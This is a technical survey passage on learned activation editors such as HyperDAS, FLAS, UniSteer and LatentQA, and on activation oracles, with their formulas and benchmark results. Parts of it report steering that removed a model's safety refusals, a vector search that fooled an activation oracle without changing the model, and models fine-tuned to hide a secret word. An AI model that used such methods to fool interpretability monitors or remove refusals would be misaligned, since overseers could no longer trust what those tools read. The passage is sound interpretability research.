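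An editor that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, so its Disentangle score is 50. A score of 100 may be impossible because, as Huang and colleagues point out, some attributes may be inseparable inside the model. For example, a city's country determines its continent. A later competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), also used RAVEL and let entrants choose tokens separately for each example, as HyperDAS does.

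The main comparison is with MDAS, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. MDAS builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from pairs of prompts with known correct answers. It learns one subspace per attribute, and a person chooses the token, normally the last one in the entity's name. These are the Cause and Iso scores on Llama-3-8B:

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
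|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS improved on MDAS most for cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, it changed the intended attribute only about half the time, no more often than MDAS, and did better because it disturbed other attributes less. Some of its advantage may come from editing more of the prompt, since it selected several tokens in 53% of cases while MDAS always edits one.

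These scores come from a separate editor for each entity type. A single HyperDAS trained on all five averaged 80.7, still above MDAS. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train as MDAS did for one attribute. But its memory use does not grow as attributes are added, so it needs less memory than MDAS for about 13 or more attributes.

The table does not show whether HyperDAS can handle a new instruction. The test prompts were new, but every attribute in the test had also appeared in training. HyperSteer has passed a harder test of the natural-language part of the task, because it was tested on concepts held out of training.

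### Finding the answer or inserting it

Training rewards HyperDAS whenever the target model outputs "France". HyperDAS might learn to find where the target model stores countries, or it might learn some other change that produces the right word. The difference matters little for HyperSteer, because its purpose is to control the output. But HyperDAS is a research tool, and if it inserts the answer itself, a successful patch is evidence about how HyperDAS was trained rather than about the target model.

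Because of this worry, Sun and colleagues limited what HyperDAS can do. One limit comes from patching itself, which copies only values that the target model computed for the donor prompt. Huang and colleagues recommend this because most conceivable edits would set an activation to values that no input produces. Patching only partly prevents this, since the combination of copied and existing values may still be new. In the small example, (2, 5, −1) occurred in neither run.

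Sun and colleagues also hid the mention of the attribute in the base prompt, and every token after it, from the editor, because HyperDAS had learned to use those tokens as a shortcut. Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the instruction is to locate the latitude. A correct patch changes the latitude and leaves the answer as "Austria". An editor with access to the whole prompt can detect that the question is about the country, change nothing, and still get a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from country.

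HyperDAS also needed a limit on its choice of tokens. During training, it can blend activations, for example by replacing the activation at "nna" with a mix of 70% of the activation at "Paris" and 30% of the original. In the final test, it discards the blends and keeps a pairing only if that pairing has the highest score for both of its tokens. To prepare for this, a penalty during the second half of training discourages HyperDAS from copying one donor token into many base tokens.

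Sun and colleagues compared three strengths of this penalty on the occupations data. With blending allowed, all three editors had Disentangle scores of about 94, although only the one with the intermediate penalty made a specific patch. The editor trained without the penalty copied the donor's last subject token into most of the base prompt. The one trained with too strong a penalty mixed many activations together, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering than to interpretation. Both of these editors failed once software enforced one-to-one pairs.

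The last limit is that the unrestricted version of HyperDAS can read a concept from one token position and write it to a different one. If a concept is stored in one place, an editor should use that place for both. For city names of three tokens, the unrestricted version read from the last token in at least 95% of donor prompts but usually wrote to the second-last token of the base prompt. The symmetric version, trained with the order of the two prompts randomly swapped, used the last token for both.

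Requiring symmetry slightly improved the result for cities but lowered the average Disentangle score from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above MDAS. A single symmetric editor for all five entity types scored 54.8, little better than no edit. HyperDAS therefore set its record without the constraint that would most directly support a claim to have found where a concept is stored.

HyperDAS's behavior in late layers raises the same doubt. At layer 29, it often wrote to punctuation in JSON-formatted prompts. Sun and colleagues describe these as positions not previously known to store attributes. The positions may store attributes, or they may just be convenient places to push the output towards a chosen word.

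The loss can add to the problem. HyperDAS uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a stronger push towards the donor's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that plain DAS trained with this loss often moved the output further than copying the entire activation did, even though DAS copies only part of that activation. They removed most of the excess by changing only the loss, so that DAS was trained to match the effect the network itself produces.

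### Successors in 2026

HyperDAS needs a donor prompt for every patch, and its training needs the correct answer for every pair of prompts. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, removed both requirements, though their system takes a list of possible answers instead of a natural-language instruction. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher lists the option labels and states a rule, such as "the edited prompt should take the donor's position". The target model's probabilities for those labels then serve as the training targets. A small controller learns to write inside the resulting subspace, so a researcher can request an answer without a donor. Its edits are capped at roughly the size of the largest changes that real donors cause.

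On multiple-choice questions, the controller produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time. On a task about carrying digits in addition, it scored 63.7%, where chance is 50%. Muratore and Mathis also attached a controller to a subspace from principal component analysis, which picks the directions where activations vary most without searching for the variable. This controller still produced the requested multiple-choice answer 83.9% of the time, so being able to control an answer through a subspace is weak evidence that the model stores the answer there. On RAVEL, their method did worse than DAS.

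Other successors follow HyperSteer and aim only at control. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork that steers a model to answer questions as a particular person would, based on that person's survey answers. An encoder condenses the answers into 32 numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into a steering vector for layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With about 130 answers per person from the World Values Survey, the steered model predicted the remaining answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the same model did with all those answers in its prompt instead. On a second survey, the two methods were about equally accurate. The hypernetwork has only 2.4 million parameters, perhaps because it doesn't have to process instructions.

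HyperTransport, by Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, edits image generators and is also small, about a thousandth of the size of its target model. It starts from an embedding, a vector that a separate model called CLIP computes from a description such as "Van Gogh style". For each number a in the selected activations, it predicts a multiplier w and an offset b:

a → (1 − λ)a + λ(wa + b)

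The strength λ runs from 0 to 1. With w = 1.5 and b = 1, a value of 2 becomes 4 at full strength and 3 at half strength. Training compares the distribution of edited activations with the distribution that descriptions of the style produce, so it doesn't need a matching picture for each prompt, whereas HyperSteer needs a matching answer. If the edited values are 1 and 3 and the desired values are 2 and 5, pairing them in sorted order gives gaps of 1 and 2, and the loss is their average, 1.5.

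Maiorca and colleagues tested HyperTransport on 158 held-out concepts with the image generator DMD2. It produced each edit in 0.26 seconds. The best comparable method took 936 seconds to fit each concept and showed the concepts about equally well. People also compared HyperTransport with prompting on DMD2 and a second generator. They preferred HyperTransport's rendering of the concept in 95 cases and prompting's in 40, and had no preference in another 150. They found HyperTransport's pictures less faithful to the original request, and on DMD2 43.7% of them passed, compared with 57.7% for prompting.

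HyperTransport's clearest advantage was control over strength. When Maiorca and colleagues prompted DMD2 for "25%" or "75%" of a style, the percentage made little difference, while raising λ steadily strengthened the style. Because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, a reference picture can also replace the description, although the concept then comes out more weakly. HyperTransport applies the same edit everywhere in the image, so it can give a whole scene the look of a Caravaggio but cannot restyle a single object in it.

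## Networks that move activations step by step along a text-guided path

HyperSteer can write a different vector for each user prompt, but it still adds that same vector to every token's activation, whatever the activation already contains. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found signs that this is too crude, because the best steering direction differed between regions of a single set of activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) concludes more generally that no single vector can suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input.

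Two editors from May 2026 learn a velocity field, a function v(h, t, c) that takes the current activation h, a time t and the instruction c, and returns the direction and speed of the next small step. The editor moves the activation a little way, applies the function again at the new position, and repeats. Only the final activation goes on to the target model's later layers.

### How FLAS edits an activation

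In FLAS (flow-based activation steering), the editor by Jin and colleagues, the activation follows the velocity field from time 0 to time T:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

A computer can only approximate this continuous movement. FLAS uses Euler's method, which divides the time into N equal steps and holds the velocity constant during each one:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Suppose an activation h is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach 1, and its velocity is 1 − h, so it slows as it approaches 1. With T = 2 and three steps, each step covers two-thirds of the remaining distance, moving h to 0.667, 0.889 and 0.963. With one step, the initial velocity of 1 applies for the whole time, and h overshoots to 2.

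An activation that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.981 after the same three steps, so it moves by 0.481, half as far as the one that started at 0. A steering vector would have moved both by the same amount, because it corresponds to a velocity that does not depend on h or t. With such a velocity, the path is a straight line and T is an ordinary strength setting.

Three steps roughly approximate the exact path, which ends at 0.865 in this example. But FLAS takes the same three steps in training and in use, so it only has to learn velocities that work with those steps.

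The network that computes the velocity resembles one extra transformer layer:

1. A frozen copy of the target model's first two layers encodes the instruction once.
2. At each step, the network adds a signal for the current time to the activation at every token.
3. Through cross-attention, each activation draws on the encoded instruction.
4. Each activation also attends to earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then completes the velocity.
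5. Software moves each activation by T/3 times its velocity. After three rounds, the results go on to the next layer.

For Gemma-2-2B, this network has about 98 million trainable parameters, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion. But it runs three times for every new token, which makes generation 1.52 times slower on Gemma-2-2B and 1.39 times slower on Gemma-2-9B. HyperSteer does almost all of its extra computation before the first token.

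### Random strengths and a diversity penalty

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on much the same concepts as HyperSteer, with the same kind of loss on written answers, but made two additions.

They drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 at each training step so that the velocities would remain useful over paths of different lengths. A user can then change the strength without retraining.

They also penalized the network for giving different instructions similar velocities. Early in training, the loss does little to distinguish one instruction from another, and the network could settle on a single direction for all of them. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the last-step velocities of examples with different instructions:

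total loss = answer loss + 0.1 × average cosine similarity

The penalty matters most at high strengths. On Gemma-2-2B at T = 4, twice the longest time used in training, the average fluency score was about 0.85 out of 2 with the penalty and 0.2 without it.

A larger T usually brings out more of the concept, but nothing in training ties a particular T to a particular amount, because the written answer used in training is the same whether T is 0.5 or 2. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrated T after training. They measured how strongly a trait appeared at several values of T, fitted a rising curve, and read off the T for the score they wanted. For a sycophancy score of 60 out of 100 on Qwen3-8B, the curve gave T = 1.486, and answers to new questions averaged 56.3. After further training of the editor, a score of 60 required T = 1.22 for "evil" and 0.61 for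 "hallucinating". The calibrated requests missed their targets by 4.7 to 6.2 points on average, but 6 to 14 of the 28 requests per model were outside the range the editor could reach.

### Did FLAS beat prompting?

Jin and colleagues fixed T at 2 for every instruction and did no tuning per concept. On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with published prompting scores of 0.762 and 1.091. With the smaller model, it scored 1.025 on concepts from the training set, only 0.010 higher than on held-out concepts.

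The lead over prompting is large on the 2B model but doubtful on the 9B model, where it is 0.022. In the 2B tests, the choice of 100 held-out concepts could by itself shift the average by about 0.04. The prompting scores also came from different concepts, because Wu and colleagues had not published their held-out list.

A later test did not reproduce the 9B editor's lead over prompting. *DIAL* (2026), which introduces a competing editor, tested the released version of FLAS and the prompting baseline on the same 100 concepts. It limited answers to AxBench's usual 128 tokens, whereas Jin and colleagues had allowed 256. FLAS scored 0.987 and prompting scored 1.060.

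AxBench also gives credit to bad answers, since none of its marks depends on whether an answer is true. One held-out concept was "numerical references or identifiers". When asked why stars are hard to see from a city, the edited Gemma-2-2B cited a US government agency for a count of 181,000 artificial lights and mentioned "$1,200 in damages to the environment". When asked about Nietzsche's influence, it made up a rating system for his ideas with codes such as "A10B5". Both answers scored 1.2, and Jin and colleagues print them as successes next to prompted answers that scored 0 for leaving out the concept.

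### What the steps contribute

Jin and colleagues changed one part of FLAS at a time and scored each version on the same held-out concepts with Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Full FLAS, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No attention to earlier tokens | 0.969 |
| No cross-attention to the instruction | 0.109 |

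Without cross-attention, the network cannot use the instruction. Its score of 0.109 is lower than the roughly 0.16 that unedited models scored on other AxBench concepts, so editing activations without using the instruction is probably worse than not editing them.

Going from one step to three raised FLAS's score by 0.178, and further steps added almost nothing. But the one-step version already scored 0.229 above HyperSteer's published 0.608, so more than half of FLAS's advantage over HyperSteer comes from something other than the extra steps. The most likely source is that FLAS computes a separate movement for each token, even when it takes only one step. In the three-step version, the movements at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas adding the same vector at every token would give 1.

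Jin and colleagues studied the paths using the ten-step version. The activations for all the concepts they plotted started in a similar direction, then turned sharply towards a region specific to each concept. At T = 2 and above, the late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another and below 0.25 with the early steps. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step paths that vary from token to token.

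The evidence for variation between tokens is better than the evidence for curvature. The paths show only what this network learned, and its training may have encouraged them to bend. The diversity penalty applies only to the last step, so it pushes concepts apart there but doesn't stop them from coinciding in the early steps. DIAL's editor is also a counterexample to the need for curved paths. It computes a direction and a threshold for each token. If the activation falls short of the threshold, the editor moves it there in a single step and may then adjust its length. In *DIAL*'s comparison on Gemma-2-9B, this editor scored 1.036 on held-out concepts, while FLAS scored 0.987 on the same concepts.

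### More concepts, and other kinds of instruction

FLAS needs a large training set to generalize. Its held-out score on Gemma-2-2B rose with each increase in training concepts, from 9 to about 16,000, and was still rising at the largest size. It passed the prompting score between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Yang and colleagues found that HyperSteer kept more of its full effect than FLAS when there were few examples per concept, and FLAS also lost more than half of its gain when requests were in other languages.

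Training on thousands of concepts did not enable FLAS to induce personality traits well. *Persona Dosing* tested the ordinary version on "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", recording the highest trait score at which answers still averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, FLAS scored 13.3, while a fixed vector computed from contrasting answers scored 41.9. Further training on 1,250 examples, including 1,050 answers that showed one of seven traits, raised FLAS's score to 75.1. An editor can accept any text instruction, but how well it carries one out depends on whether its training included instructions of that kind.

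### How UniSteer edits by inversion

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a velocity field guided by text, but trains it to model what activations look like under each description, without using the target model's answers to edited activations.

Its training method, flow matching, comes from image generation. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) describes it as learning a velocity that carries samples of random noise to samples of real data. In UniSteer, the data are activations. The target model processes a text with a known label, such as a sycophantic answer, and software records an activation a₁ and pairs it with a description such as "Be sycophantic". It then draws random noise a₀ of the same size and picks a time t between 0 and 1. The point at time t on the straight line between them is:

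aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁

Moving along this line from a₀ to a₁ takes a constant velocity of a₁ − a₀. The network receives aₜ, t, the description c, the layer and the token position, and the loss is its squared error in predicting that velocity:

loss = ‖v(aₜ, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

If the noise is −1 and the activation is 3, then at t = 0.25 the point is 0 and the correct velocity is 4. If the noise is −2 and the activation is 6, the point at t = 0.25 is also 0, but the correct velocity is 8. The network receives the same input in both cases, so if they are equally common, it learns the average velocity, 6. Because of this averaging, the resulting paths can curve even though each training line is straight.

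To edit an activation, UniSteer runs the flow backwards and then forwards:

1. It starts at t = 1 with the target model's own activation and a source description of its present behavior.
2. It follows the flow for the source description back to an earlier time τ, where the activation is partly noise.
3. It follows the flow for the target description, meaning the behavior the user wants, forward to t = 1.
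4. Software puts the result into the target model's middle layer.

The edit strength is λ = 1 − τ. At λ = 0 the activation doesn't change, and at λ = 1 UniSteer takes it all the way back to noise before rebuilding it.

A small example shows what survives this process. Suppose one number in the activation averages 2 in neutral answers and 6 in sycophantic ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the network has learned both flows perfectly, an activation of 2.5 becomes:

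2.5 + 4 × (1 − τ/√(τ² + (1 − τ)²))

Full inversion gives 6.5. The activation started 0.5 above the neutral average and ends 0.5 above the sycophantic average, so it keeps its offset from the average. At λ = 0.5, the result is 3.67, less than a third of the way from the starting activation to 6.5.

Shi and colleagues strengthen the edit with classifier-free guidance, another technique from image generation. During training, they sometimes leave the description blank, so the network also learns a velocity without one. When UniSteer edits an activation, it exaggerates the difference between the two velocities. They searched guidance strengths from 8 to 30 for personality traits and from 50 to 70 for AxBench. Guidance this strong may push activations well outside the range the network learned, which weakens the case for using a model of natural activations.

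### UniSteer as a classifier

UniSteer can also label activations. For each candidate label, it inverts the activation partway, rebuilds it under the same label, and measures the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. It then chooses the label with the smallest distance.

The classifier depends on the imprecision of Euler steps. An exact flow is reversible, so moving an activation forward and back under the same label would return it to its starting point, and every label would score 0. With finite steps, the error is smaller when the velocity changes little along the path, so the classifier works to the extent that the right label gives a smoother path.

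UniSteer's accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless texts, was 80% to 85% across three target models. LoReFT, which had to be trained specifically for the task, scored 77% to 80%.

### Where UniSteer wins and where it does not

Shi and colleagues trained one UniSteer per target model on about 270,000 examples. They compared it with four activation editors that they fitted separately to each trait, concept or type of constraint. Each cell below gives the unedited model's score, the best score among those four editors, and UniSteer's score:

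| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits (0–100) | 19.4 / 67.3 / 72.0 | 4.1 / 54.7 / 77.7 | 5.1 / 80.7 / 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 64.0 / 72.5 / 68.0 | 54.4 / 73.9 / 71.4 | 85.9 / 87.7 / 90.8 |
| AxBench (0–2) | 0 / 0.42 / 0.36 | 0 / 0.56 / 0.74 | 0 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Up to 5 constraints (%) | 12.9 / 14.5 / 14.7 | 11.0 / 13.7 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 21.3 / 21.5 |
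| Up to 10 constraints (%) | 5.6 / 5.8 / 6.8 | 5.0 / 5.2 / 6.6 | 10.4 / 11.5 / 13.1 |

UniSteer had the highest trait score on all three models, though on Qwen2.5-7B it was only about one point ahead of a simple difference of averages. These scores exclude answers the judge rated 40 or lower for coherence, so an editor can make some answers incoherent without lowering its trait score.

TruthfulQA measures the share of answers that are both true and informative. It is the best test of transfer in the table because Shi and colleagues kept it out of the training data. UniSteer scored higher than the unedited model each time, but it had the highest score only on Qwen2.5-7B.

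The AxBench test used only ten concepts, so each counts for a tenth of every average. UniSteer beat LoReFT on both Qwen models but lost to it on Llama-3.2-1B. UniSteer's training data included AxBench material, and Shi and colleagues do not present the ten concepts as held out, so these scores do not measure the same thing as FLAS's.

The last two rows come from RECAST, a set of requests with several requirements at once. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement that software can check. One request was for a bakery's promotional email that used "artisan breads" once and "handmade bread" once. The unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B met neither requirement, and UniSteer met both. UniSteer puts all the requirements into one description, while the other editors have to combine separate directions that can interfere with one another. UniSteer's edits also varied by token position. When an answer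 had to begin in a certain way, the edits pointed most strongly towards that requirement at the first tokens.

UniSteer's gains on RECAST were small, however. Its best gain, on Qwen2.5-7B with up to ten constraints, amounts to 13 more fully correct answers if the test had 498 requests, a number that fits most of the published percentages. With up to five constraints, UniSteer only tied with the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, and another editor beat it on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

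The RECAST prompts state the requirements, so the unedited model's score is also a prompting baseline. The other tests have no such baseline, and a prompt might have done as well as UniSteer or better. UniSteer also had more tuning than FLAS. Shi and colleagues chose its edit strength, guidance and number of steps separately for each target model and test.

### Two training objectives

FLAS, like HyperSteer, learns from the effect of its edits on the target model's output. Any activation that makes the written answer more likely lowers the loss, even one that the target model would never compute by itself. FLAS therefore needs a suitable written answer for every training example and relies on those answers to define the concept well.

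UniSteer learns only from recorded activations and their descriptions, so it can train on any labelled text without generating new answers. But this works only if activations recorded while the target model reads sycophantic text also make it write sycophantic text. This can fail, as with Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature, which was strongly active on the word but did not help the model produce it. UniSteer's loss would not reveal such a failure. Detecting it requires generating answers and scoring them, which Shi and colleagues do after training, in their search over guidance settings.

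UniSteer can also classify activations, because its objective trains it to match them with descriptions, whereas FLAS learns only how to move them. But UniSteer is slower to apply. On AxBench, its inversion alone takes 30 Euler steps, while FLAS completes its whole edit in three.

DIAL's training combines features of both. Like FLAS's editor, DIAL's learns from the target model's output, but it needs no written answers. It learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities the target model gives with the instruction in its prompt, as well as probabilities for strengths between and beyond the prompted and unprompted versions. Each strength therefore has its own training target, unlike the values of FLAS's T. Over the range of strengths used in training, the average concept mark rose by 1.21 points for DIAL's editor and by 0.66 for FLAS.

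## Steering with gradients from a model that answers questions about activations

A network trained only to read activations can also be used to edit them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's persona?" from another model's activations. To steer with such a model, software uses gradients to find a change in the activations that makes the user's desired answer more likely.

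### How LatentQA trains its decoder

Pan and colleagues call the question-answering task LatentQA and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. The training works as follows:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction, such as "Make your next sentence contain alliteration". It expands the instruction into a dialogue, then writes questions and answers about it.
2. The target model processes the dialogue with the instruction at the start, while software records activations at layer 15 of its 32 layers.
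3. The decoder, which begins as a copy of the target model, receives those activations at its lowest layer, followed by a question in ordinary text.
4. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to make the written answer more likely.

The training set's 16,732 examples cover goals like this one, personas, and facts supplied in the prompt. Some examples include activations only from the tokens after the instruction, so the decoder can't read the instruction itself and has to use whatever information about it attention has carried into later tokens.

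Pan and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to pose as one of 25 scientists, none of whom appeared in the training data. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 read the whole conversation and the decoder received only activations from the user's messages. On factual questions, the decoder was right about countries' currencies 86.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained for that one question), but the probe was better at naming the positions athletes play.

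### From a wanted answer to an edit

Suppose a user wants a less biased target model. The user writes the question "Is the assistant biased?" and the answer "No". For an activation h, the decoder's loss is:

loss(h) = −log p(answer | h, question)

The gradient of this loss, ∇loss(h), shows how the loss responds to a small change in each number of h. Moving against it makes "No" more likely:

h → h − η ∇loss(h)

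Here η is the step size. The decoder's weights no longer change.

In a small example, h is (1, 2), and the decoder gives "No" a probability of σ(2h₁ − h₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability starts at 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). With η = 0.4, one step moves h to (1.4, 1.8) and raises the probability to 0.73. The next step moves h to (1.62, 1.69) and raises it to 0.82. The steps shrink because the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the wanted answer.

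Both steps go in the same direction because this decoder is so simple. With a full language model as the decoder, the direction can depend on the activation and change from step to step, so the edit does not have to follow one fixed direction for each concept.

Software could apply these steps directly to the activations for a single prompt. In their experiments, however, Pan and colleagues carried the gradient one stage further, into the target model's weights. They added a rank-8 LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the layers up to the one the decoder reads. They then trained the adapter on many ordinary prompts so that the activations it produced would make the wanted answers likely. If w stands for the adapter's weights, the chain rule gives:

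gradient for w = (∂h/∂w)ᵀ ∇loss(h)

These experiments therefore edit the target model's weights, guided by a decoder that reads its activations. Each new instruction requires another round of training, after which the adapter works on any prompt without the decoder.

### Stereotypes, personas and harmful knowledge

Pan and colleagues' main test of control used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in whether they express a stereotype. In one pair, the people described as alcoholics live in either trailer parks or mansions. The first measure is the average gap between the log-likelihoods that the target model assigns to the two sentences. The second is how often it finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the results for Llama-3-8B were:

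| Method | Average gap | Stereotype more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompting ("Pretend you are unbiased.") | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

RepE (representation engineering) here means training the weights to imitate the effect of adding a steering vector. DPO trains the model to prefer unbiased sentences to biased ones.

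LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures, but its lead over DPO was within the margins of error. Matching DPO is still a good result, because DPO learned from a similar dataset of 2,000 labelled sentences and LatentQA used no data about stereotypes. The improvement is modest. At a gap of 4.05, one sentence in a typical pair is about 57 times as likely as the other, and at a gap of 3.70, it is about 40 times as likely.

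RepE reduced the share of stereotyped preferences but widened the average gap. According to Pan and colleagues, it overcorrected on some pairs, making the target model strongly favor the less stereotyped sentence. They suspect that bias doesn't lie along a single direction, which would put RepE at a disadvantage, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The same decoder also steered the sentiment of generated text and made Llama-3-8B write obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the steered model recommended the bridge's toll plaza. A RepE steering vector meant to have the same effect produced bridge puns that broke down into gibberish. The decoder method used a trained adapter while RepE used a fixed vector, so the adapter may account for some of the difference in fluency.

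The largest effect was on safety training. Pan and colleagues steered the target model towards the persona of a malicious expert in biology, chemistry or computer security, gave it 30 harmful requests and 30 harmless, open-ended ones, and judged the answers by hand. None of the answers contained harmful knowledge without steering, but all the answers to harmful requests and 87% of the answers to harmless ones did with it. The baseline prompt contained only the request, without a persona. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the decoder's gradient.

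### An edit that changes only the decoder's answer

The loss does not depend on what the target model does next. In the small example, if the target model's later layers used only the second number, h₂, raising h₁ from 1 to 2 would increase the decoder's probability of "No" from 0.5 to 0.88 without changing the target model's output. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, since small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can change the label without changing what a person sees.

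Pan and colleagues guard against this mainly by measuring the target model's own behavior. If the gradient had affected only the decoder, the stereotype scores and the refusals would have stayed the same. Training an adapter probably helps too, because a low-rank change that has to work on many prompts has less freedom to exploit a quirk of one activation. The adapter could still learn an offset that makes the decoder answer "No" whatever the prompt.

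These checks apply only to the instructions that Pan and colleagues tested. For a new instruction, a low loss does not show that the edit worked, so someone still has to examine the target model's output. Pan and colleagues also argue that successful steering is evidence that the decoder is not hallucinating its answers. Successful steering does show that the decoder's gradients are related to something the target model uses, but a gradient can be useful on average even if many individual answers are wrong. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) also found that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have.

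### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a more general version of the LatentQA decoder, called an activation oracle. They used about a million training examples, sixty times as many as Pan and colleagues, and added two kinds of task. The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and predicts the words before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. They built oracles for four target models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, and trained them on activations from three depths.

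The oracles could read some information that was absent from the text. In one test, the target models had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four such auditing tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty.

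A change in how the oracle receives activations matters for steering. Pan and colleagues replaced the decoder's own activation with the recorded one. Karvonen and colleagues add the recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

h → h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle therefore receives the same input for v and 2v, so its gradient can be used to find a direction for a steering vector but not to determine how strong the edit should be.

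### Steering with an oracle, and deceiving it

Karvonen and colleagues used their oracles for reading. *Dreaming Vectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small project that steered with one. It started from random noise and adjusted a vector v until the oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave a chosen answer a probability above 99%:

loss = max(0, −log p(answer) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

The second term keeps the vector's length close to 1. Software then added 300v to the target model's activations at layer 21. The target model's weights stayed frozen, unlike in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

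The chosen answer to the question "What group of animals is the model thinking about?" was "Bird". When asked for five animals, the unedited target model named an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector added, it named a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

A second search looked for a vector that would produce the same answer from the oracle while changing the target model as little as possible. Its loss penalized changes to the target model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. The resulting vector also raised the oracle's probability of "Bird" above 99%, but the target model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, the target model began to repeat itself and still named no birds. All three attempts had the same result.

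The bird vector is direct evidence that an edit can produce the desired answer from the reader model without changing the target model's behavior. Bird was the only concept for which the second search worked reliably, and that search was designed to find such a vector, so the result does not show how often ordinary gradient steering fails this way. The ordinary search was also unreliable. By the post's rough estimate, most examples showed the intended effect only about 40% of the time. One vector made the target model treat the user as a man only when it was subtracted instead of added, and another vector for "man" also made the model answer in Dutch.

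Nearly all the vectors had cosine similarities below 0.05 with steering vectors computed from contrasting examples of the same concepts. The oracle also identified the concepts from those steering vectors, so very different directions can produce the same answer. A search based only on the answer therefore does not favor the direction that the target model uses.

### Why a reader can give a poor gradient

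An oracle can infer things that the target model has not. Anthropic's summary of the work on Activation Oracles gives the example of a target model whose activations encode several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might infer this from the facts itself. If someone then steers towards "The user is Irish", the gradient could strengthen the encoding of those facts without adding the conclusion.

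The oracle may also rely on its own knowledge and largely ignore the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found this with questions about topics censored in Chinese models. On arithmetic problems, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A gradient from such an oracle would have little connection to what the target model is computing.

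Training can even teach an oracle not to report a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that hid a secret word. In the clearest case, these oracles named the word only 35% of the time if it had been present throughout their training, while an oracle trained on the original model named it 94% of the time. The word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to name it. Raising the probability of such a word may therefore mean overcoming the oracle's learned tendency not to say it, without necessarily adding anything to the target model.

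Better training data helps. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that LatentQA's questions often require details that activations do not contain, which encourages guessing. Training on new questions about the target model's own reasoning, together with other changes, raised their oracles' overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracles still hallucinate frequently, and the researchers expect natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text and back, to be a better basis for training.

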